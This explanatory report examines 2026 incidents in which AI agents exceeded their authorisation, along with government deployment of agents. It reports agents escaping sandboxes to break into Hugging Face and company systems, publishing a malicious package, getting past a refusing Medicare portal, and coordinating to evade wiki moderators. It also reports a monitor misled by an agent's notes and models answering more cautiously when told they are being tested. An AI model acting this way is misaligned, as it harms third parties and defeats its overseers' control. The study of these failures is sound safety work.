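### How long it took for the owners to find out

| Incident (2026) | Agent's action | Company found it | Company told the owner |
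|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August, by most accounts | During a review begun in July | 8 October |
| Anthropic's three misconfigured evaluations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |

Services Australia was notified 83 days after the break-in, and OpenAI's security team had known about it for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 am to an address the agency provides for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email was sent. The Australian government had good reason to complain about OpenAI's delay, but it was itself responsible for more than a week of delay.

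Services Australia had not itself detected the agent. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its evaluations, and neither had noticed anything. Outsiders therefore know about most of these cases only because the developers searched their own records and chose to report what they found.

Fortune (2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a German wiki. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the episode. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company had classed it as model misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, rather than as a security incident. OpenAI has since said that its disclosure practices "need to expand". A letter to the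 company from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cites a Time report in which an unnamed OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". This evidence is third-hand, but it fits the pattern of late discovery.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's evaluations

The most serious known case affected a company, not a government. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the test. They escaped OpenAI's isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and might have held the answers. OpenAI apparently did not learn of this for several days. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called it "the most severe event we've seen".

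OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what had happened, but OpenAI set the terms. In a second letter, Casar's office complains that the investigators had six days of supervised access, could not see all of the models' output, and could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also warned that they could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

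The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to find a secret hidden on a fictional network and told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, that the first had missed.

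### Faulty tests or models that will not stop

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There are good reasons to accept this view. Someone had left a connection open, the instructions were false, and no prompt stated which systems were off limits. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another Irregular test, in which one of OpenAI's models exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target. Since models from two companies failed in much the same way in Irregular's faulty tests, the tests probably contributed to the failures.

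McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, similarly argues that these were containment failures that ordinary controls would have prevented. The attacks relied mostly on common weaknesses such as poor passwords.

In September, however, Anthropic withdrew its explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their working notes, the text a model produces between tool calls. A fuller analysis found that the models' reasoning was biased, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It also found recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

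The most useful evidence came from rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents and changing the information they were given. If a false belief had caused the attacks, better information should have stopped them. The results varied by model.

- Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs of a real system made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
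- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An unreleased research model had broken off its attack after concluding that the target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on.

A properly written prompt might therefore have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but probably not what Mythos 5 did. The research model's result also suggests that it was partly luck that the newest of the three models in the July report stopped by itself, which Anthropic and McKerchar had both found somewhat encouraging.

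Anthropic also showed Mythos 5's tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to identify the system as real. The model could evidently tell from the tool results that the system was real, but it did so less accurately in the middle of a task that depended on the answer.

A common explanation is that developers train agents by rewarding them for finished tasks, so an agent is rewarded for getting round an obstacle but not for giving up at it. The direct evidence for this is incomplete. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behaviour appeared in some training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. Adding training on good conduct reduced it. However, the search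 concentrated on biased reasoning, so it provides less evidence about where the persistence came from.

The government cases are harder to blame on a false simulation. No account of the Medicare incident suggests that anyone had told the agent the portal was fictional, and the portal had refused its request. The visa model was meant to use a dummy form and went looking for the real one. The broken test form was a fault in the set-up, but an office agent will meet similar faults, such as broken links and expired passwords, every day. Better test environments would have kept most of these agents away from real systems, but would not have changed what the agents tended to do when they were blocked.

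### How often it happens

The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of the risk because most of those runs probably gave the model neither an open connection nor a reason to use one. The rate may also be too low, since the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but it found the visa applications and the false tip in further searches.

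Agents exceed their authorisation far more often when a test leaves no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. In each of those runs, the newer models first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems. The improvement is substantial, but 30% is still a very high rate for an agent that has run out of legitimate options.

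The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found the same problem in a test with no misconfiguration. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. However, the model was again doing a hacking exercise, which is very different from office work.

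### Which safeguards were off

Most of these agents ran without protections that ordinary customers get. In Anthropic's evaluations and the UK test, the models had no cyber safeguards, which are filters that detect and block hacking. Testers remove these filters to measure what the model itself can do. The models in Anthropic's evaluations kept their safety training, so those tests show how that training performed without the filters.

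Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It tested the protections that had been missing against records of the three main incidents. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three, and the filters in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's working notes after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on those notes. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its actions can evidently repeat the agent's mistakes.

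This is decent evidence that the filters would stop a released model from hacking strangers, but weaker evidence that they would stop actions that do not resemble hacking. Nobody told the Medicare agent to attack anything, and a filter for cyberattacks is unlikely to block a visa form. An agent with powerful credentials may never need to break in. A contractor's agent on the Pentagon's NIPRNet reportedly had administrator rights, though the contractor, Accenture, disputes the account.

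### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It later resumed them with extra controls, described in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A new filter detects when a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. When triggered, the filter blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and now has unreleased models search those sandboxes for ways out. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

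After the visa applications came to light, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the immediate danger but makes the evaluations less realistic, so a model tested only on imitation websites may behave differently on real ones. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees about confidential matters, much wider access than investigators had in the Hugging Face case.

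OpenAI halted development of its models after the Hugging Face intrusion, and in September it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the incidents on US government sites. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. It also promised to review how outside organisations test its models. Axios reported that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and had slowed or paused other releases, but that neither was stopping.

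Most of these changes protect the public from agents running inside the laboratories. A customer who gives an agent a live account and an internet connection benefits from better training and filters, but has to provide the isolation, the monitoring and a person to respond to alerts.

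## Whether agents are reliable enough for high-stakes government work

Government departments are among the customers who have to provide those protections themselves, and some of the work they want agents to do leaves little room for error. A task is high-stakes if a single failure can cause grave or irreversible harm. Most government office work is not, because somebody can correct a bad draft before it goes anywhere. Four things make a task riskier to hand over:

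- Nobody can fully undo the effect. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but it can't reverse the eviction that followed.
- The people affected cannot opt out. A customer who distrusts a bank's agent can change banks, whereas a claimant has only one benefits agency.
- Secrecy hides errors. Outsiders find many faults in ordinary software by using it, and they can't do that with a classified system.
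- Somebody has to answer for the decision in law, which requires a record of who or what made it.

| Task | A bad failure | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a memo | A false statement that a reader relies on | Usually, if someone checks the draft | The writer or a reader |
| Deciding a benefit claim | An eligible person gets no money | Partly, through back pay | The claimant, who may not know how to appeal |
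| Changing a network's defences | The agent cuts off a working system or lets an intruder in | The setting, yes; the stolen files, no | Network staff, quickly for an outage and perhaps slowly for an intruder |
| Ranking military targets | A strike kills the wrong people | No | Survivors, who cannot see how anyone chose the target |

In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, a senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A spokesperson now says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, nobody can determine whether AI contributed to his death, or calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

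### What the Pentagon has deployed

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). It sets up seven projects, including Agent Network, which is to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Enterprise Agents, covers office work, and a third, GenAI.mil, is to give commercial AI models to all three million staff, at every classification level.

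Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgement is defensible for a memo-writing tool, but the strategy also applies it to battle management.

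GenAI.mil has grown quickly since its launch in December 2025. In May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported over 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents". The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the September figure was more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of agents is less clear. In July, the Pentagon's AI chief cited "more than 100,000 custom AI agents" (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), which suggests a lower total than the May announcement did. The two figures may cover different things, such as every agent ever created and those still in use.

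Much of the known use of GenAI.mil is routine. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that staff have praised it for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, while some officials worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive data. But *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials also using the platform for reports to Congress. An invented figure in such a report could mislead the people responsible for catching the department's other mistakes.

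Testing continues despite the 30-day target. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI planned to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in July, but it arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing". ChatGPT is approved there only for unclassified work. For classified networks, the department has signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

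### Chat tools and agents that can act

These numbers are a poor measure of how much agents can do. Many platforms use the word "agent" for a chatbot with saved instructions and a few attached documents, and the Pentagon has not published how many of GenAI.mil's agents can change a file or send a message.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, on the department's phasing out of Anthropic's Claude over a dispute about its terms of use. She describes Claude's deployment on classified networks as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that produce real-world effects, such as a weapon command.

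By that account, Claude's deployment carried little of the risk that comes from an agent's own authority, but Claude could still influence what people did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had to fit the checking of all these targets into a day, though many people may have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

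Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. The safety of a chat tool therefore depends mainly on how well those people check its output. An agent with credentials needs the same checks, but they must happen before it acts.

### The Army's network agents

Army Cyber Command is giving AI agents more freedom to act. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for a few jobs, such as analysing network data. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, people check their work and retrain them, and the command gradually gives them access to the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

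Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none of its agents "have strayed to this point", and credited a "tight framework" of limits. He told the same conference that a person is in the loop for all of their work and that people check it daily (MeriTalk, 2026). The plan is to relax the limits gradually as the agents prove reliable.

Eubank's claim is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many actions the agents took. If they completed 3,000 without straying, the true rate of straying could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The claim also depends on the command noticing every case, and the AI companies discovered several of their own agents' unauthorised actions weeks or months late. A clean record under tight limits is weak evidence of how the same agents will behave under looser ones.

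Under Project Griffin, the Army wants software called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON) to read its network sensors and respond to intruders faster than people can. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) lists requirements that include an audit trail for every action and adjustable thresholds for how confident the system must be before it responds. Administrators must also have an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds at higher levels of response. More than 100 companies or teams applied, and in October the Army was about to make awards to two. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said the first awards cover autonomous responses within limits that a human operator sets.

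These requirements address the right problems, but they describe what the Army wants to buy, and no one has shown that it works. An undo function can reconnect a computer that IRON wrongly cut off, but a warning the computer should have sent an hour earlier would still arrive late. Confidence thresholds may not help much either, because even the most accurate agent in the Princeton study was barely less confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Wayne Sok, an Army official, also warned that attackers could target the agents themselves.

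### What scale does to a small error rate

Suppose an agency's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day with a 99.9% success rate. That leaves 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and succeeds at 99.9% of them. If its 100 daily failures are all misspelt names, they are a nuisance. A second agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time fails only ten times a day, but if one in ten of those failures stops somebody's disability payment, it cuts off 365 people a year. An official who compared only the success rates would choose the second agent, even though it does more harm.

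Catching failures in time matters just as much. If one failure in 1,000 is grave, the first agency has about 37 grave failures a year. Reviewers would miss about two of these if they caught 95% in time, but about 32 if they caught only 13.6%, the share of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's study.

Checking 100,000 tasks at one minute each would also take about 208 people a full eight-hour day. They would find nothing wrong with 999 of every 1,000 tasks, and few people stay alert under those conditions.

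Human workers also make mistakes, probably more than one in 1,000 on many of these tasks, so a fair comparison would measure agents against the human error rate rather than zero. But an agent tends to repeat its errors. If it misreads one kind of payslip, everyone with that kind could lose benefits before anybody notices the pattern.

### The evidence expected of safety-critical software

Engineers have long experience with software whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft controls. The US target is no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot practically confirm this, because it would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or around 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence, much of which is hard to get for a general agent.

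| Kind of evidence | Safety-critical software | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers write down what the program must do in each situation | Users make new requests in plain language |
| Traceability | Reviewers can link each requirement to the code that meets it | Nobody can point to the part of the model that implements a rule |
| Coverage | Testers can measure how much of the code their tests exercise | Nobody can list every sequence of actions |
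| Backups | Designers use components that are unlikely to fail together | Copies of one model tend to make the same errors |
| Changes | Engineers retest whatever a change affects | The supplier may replace the whole model |

The third difference is that the flexibility that makes agents useful also makes them hard to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so testers cannot list all the ways an agent might act or fail. They add that testing long sequences of actions costs much more than testing single answers, and that most organisations cannot afford reliable coverage.

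An agent's harness can meet the older standard because it is ordinary software, and engineers can verify that it never allows a particular command. An agent limited to three reversible actions might satisfy a strict safety reviewer even though nobody can verify the model. But permission rules cannot establish that an agent's judgment is correct, for example that it has ranked the right building first.

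Reliability evidence for one model does not carry over to the next. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 successes in a row. To meet the 30-day target, they would have to run and correctly mark 1,000 tests a day, and the next model may arrive soon after they finish. But keeping an old model is also risky. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded far less often than attacks on its predecessor, so an agency that spent a year thoroughly testing Opus 5 before adopting it would have used the more vulnerable model in the meantime.

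Staff also have to adjust when a model is replaced. Kahn told Scientific American that they learn where a particular model tends to go wrong. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is among the strongest critics of the military's approach. She used to check safety-critical systems in aviation and nuclear defence, and later helped OpenAI write its first safety frameworks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper she co-wrote, calls capability tests and red-teaming (simulated attacks) a "weak substitute" for military testing of whether a system is fit for its purpose. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she argues that such testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon allowed before awarding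 contracts to four AI companies, and notes that the Pentagon had halved its operational testing office.

Her figures are less convincing than her argument about fitness for purpose. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she puts the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60% and says this is little different from indiscriminate targeting. She gives no source in the interview. The range matches 2024 reports, cited by the Brennan Center, that Maven's algorithms identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Those were image-recognition systems, so the figures don't measure how accurately a current language model summarises intelligence. Her argument doesn't depend on them, because a model could score 95% on a general test and still do badly on intercepted Arabic phone calls.

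Khlaaf mentions one such error, which the Associated Press reported. A language model used by the Israeli military translated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, so the case supports both her view that models make dangerous errors and the officials' view that human checks can work, at least when the reviewer has time and knows the language.

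### Experiments with language models in crises

Researchers cannot test models in real wars, so they use simulations. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders, and all five showed some tendency to escalate, with rare cases of nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes similar results a year later for 12 newer models.

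Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the one it had announced. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

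Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Tests without deadlines would therefore have been a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 behaves under one. The sample is small, though, as each model played only 12 games against its rivals. Models may also behave differently when advising an officer than when playing a leader who is trying to win a contest.

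*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested whether models give stable answers. It used 151 scenarios written by experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, working with the company Scale AI. The researchers changed the country in charge and added extra sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model could choose not to escalate, or it could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

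| Escalation scenarios | All models | Range between models |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers the same | 43% of prompts | 25% to 72% |
| Some answers nuclear, others not | 24% of prompts | 13% to 42% |

An officer who asks once could not know that the same question might produce a nuclear threat the second time. Consistency did not guarantee caution either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when the acting country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

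Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself. The researchers left the models' randomness setting fairly high and shuffled the order of the options each time. They had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would disagree with one another just as often. The multiple-choice format also ruled out sensible replies such as asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues stress that a model inside a configured military system could behave differently, and call for separate tests of such systems.

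A third experiment raises doubts about testing in general. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers. Half the prompts began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

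Adding that sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of the 20 with it. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so these results are not limited to older systems.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive, and few real evaluations are so obviously tests. The scenarios were also far simpler than any real decision. Even so, if a procurement office tests a model for restraint in an obvious safety evaluation, the model may show more restraint than it will when officers use it.

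### Whether people catch the errors

The usual answer to all these problems is to have a person check the agent's work, but people often trust automated advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

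Decisions about individuals show the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving people a computer-generated score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities. The participants had anchored on the score. A benefits office that adds a human reviewer to satisfy the law may therefore keep much of the software's bias.

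Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

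In the trials used to measure automation bias, the civilians followed wrong AI advice 9% of the time, and the cadets were less prone to do so. The cadets also considered how well tested the AI was, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in training. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

However, the cadets were already better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52% for the civilians. Someone who knows the right answer has less reason to accept a wrong one, so skill may explain part of what looks like better judgement about AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors also followed wrong AI suggestions less often overall than members of the public, which suggests that knowing the subject gives at least some protection. The civilians were also surveyed in 2022, three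 years before the cadets.

None of these experiments closely resembles months of supervising an agent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of the studies it reviewed used simulated AI instead of a working system. In a position paper that draws heavily on research into older automation, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills and attention they need to oversee them. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a more reliable agent's errors, which would cancel part of the benefit.

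People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A rule that people must always make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

### How much autonomy to allow

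In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, Anthropic says that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians. Anthropic lost its government business by holding to this position, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. But the quoted passage gives no error rate and no standard for how reliable a model would have to be. It also does not cover most of the tasks discussed here, including ranking targets for a person to approve.

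OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful" uses but asked for "human responsibility" for the use of force. The Decoder notes that this is weaker than Anthropic's "human oversight", because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having reviewed it. OpenAI's agreement reportedly keeps its models on cloud networks and out of weapons.

Army officials argue for giving agents autonomy in stages. Pugh says attackers already use AI and will continue to do so whatever rules the United States adopts, so defenders who refuse it will be at a disadvantage. This is a serious argument in network defence, where an intruder may copy files before an analyst has finished reading an alert. In such cases, holding agents back would let more attacks succeed. Supervised use also produces evidence that no laboratory test can, because the agents work on the Army's own network with its peculiar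 software.

The argument is weaker for work without that time pressure. A benefits office, for example, isn't racing an adversary to a decision. Even in targeting, an agent that ranks targets in seconds can't safely save much time if an officer still needs ten minutes to check each one.

Staged autonomy also depends on the evidence used to justify giving an agent more freedom. Eubank says his staff ask, for each task, whether to let the agent do it alone or keep a person checking. A run of approved actions is poor evidence for that choice if the reviewers have stopped reading closely. The command could test for this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could also require agents to requalify for autonomy whenever the underlying model changes. Neither Eubank nor Pugh has said publicly whether the Army does either.

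## The restrictions governments have placed on agents

Governments have let the office that runs an agent make most of the decisions about how freely it can act. The restrictions they have adopted or proposed target four things, and a rule that deals with one may do little about the others.

| Target | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of software | China's limits on OpenClaw in state offices | Staff switch to a similar agent with the same access |
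| A supplier | The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | Another company's model gets the same access |
| A level of access | Advice from six cyber agencies against broad access | The agent misuses the narrow access it keeps |
| A duty to report | Bills on AI incidents in the US Congress | The report arrives after the harm |

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, announced guidance on agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), divides the risks into five categories.

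- Privilege: the agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals its identity. One example is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration: the set-up is insecure. The software might check the agent's permissions once at start-up, for instance, and keep relying on that answer after circumstances change.
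- Behaviour: the agent acts in ways its developers did not intend. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- Structure: agents, tools and outside components depend on one another, so a single error or compromised part can affect the rest.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which agent or design decision caused an outcome, because the logs are fragmented and the reasoning is hard to follow.

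The categories overlap, as the agencies' main example of privilege risk shows.

1. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch.
2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust it without checking.
3. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and gains the agent's access along with it.
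4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent taking actions it was allowed to take.

This is another confused deputy problem, with a payment system in place of Tymshare's billing file. The attacker got in through a tool that the organisation considered low-risk, so a security review of only the important systems would have missed it. If the agent had been able to prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker would also have had to fool a person.

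The agencies advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the Pentagon has planned. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, endorsed this advice less than four months after Hegseth's strategy called for agents in battle management.

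Other passages are less strict. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. They also recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The limit to low-risk tasks could therefore be permanent or a starting point. If it is permanent, the Army should not be using agents to defend its networks, but if it is a starting point, the Army's staged approach is close to what the agencies recommend.

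The limit seems to apply now, with room to relax it as the evidence improves. The agencies tell organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". But they do not define a low-risk task or say how much evidence would justify going further, so an office that wants to expand its use of agents can easily conclude that it has enough. CISA made this easier because its announcement repeated the warning about broad access but left out the limit to low-risk tasks.

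Some of the more specific advice would have helped in cases described earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to review any request to delete logs. They also suggest that organisations consider eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them.

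Their suggestion that redundant agents check one another's work would be more useful if the agents ran on different models, or if an ordinary program checked the result.

All of this is advice without legal force. The document includes a disclaimer that it is general in nature, and it sets no penalties. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but did not do so here. An organisation can give the advice more force by writing it into contracts or requiring compliance before it approves a system.

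### Access limits in civilian government

Civilian agencies in the United States have binding rules on AI, but these mostly depend on how an agency uses the output. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The requirements include testing such systems before use and providing human oversight. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

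A rule based on use works well for a model that helps decide benefit claims. It works less well for an agent that tidies a shared drive, because the rule could easily classify it as routine office software. The agent makes no decisions about anyone, but with an administrator's account it could delete thousands of case files. A rule based on access would not classify it as routine.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requested comments on agent security, including ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access to the systems around it. Princeton replied that agents fail even without adversaries. If officials accept this, they will need to limit access even for agents that resist every prompt injection.

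In September two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed a bill that would have NIST write security standards for agents within a year. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them. Gottheimer said the bill would help companies identify the agents on their networks and know who is behind them. That would make incidents easier to investigate, but an agent could still delete the wrong folder even if its owner had been verified.

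Axios also describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Vetting could show whether a product has sensible defaults, but not whether a local administrator later gave the agent too much access.

### China's limits on OpenClaw

China has restricted one particular program, OpenClaw. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. Some told staff who had already installed it to report it to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. At some state banks and agencies, the ban also covered personal phones connected to the employer's network. Other notices allowed OpenClaw with prior approval.

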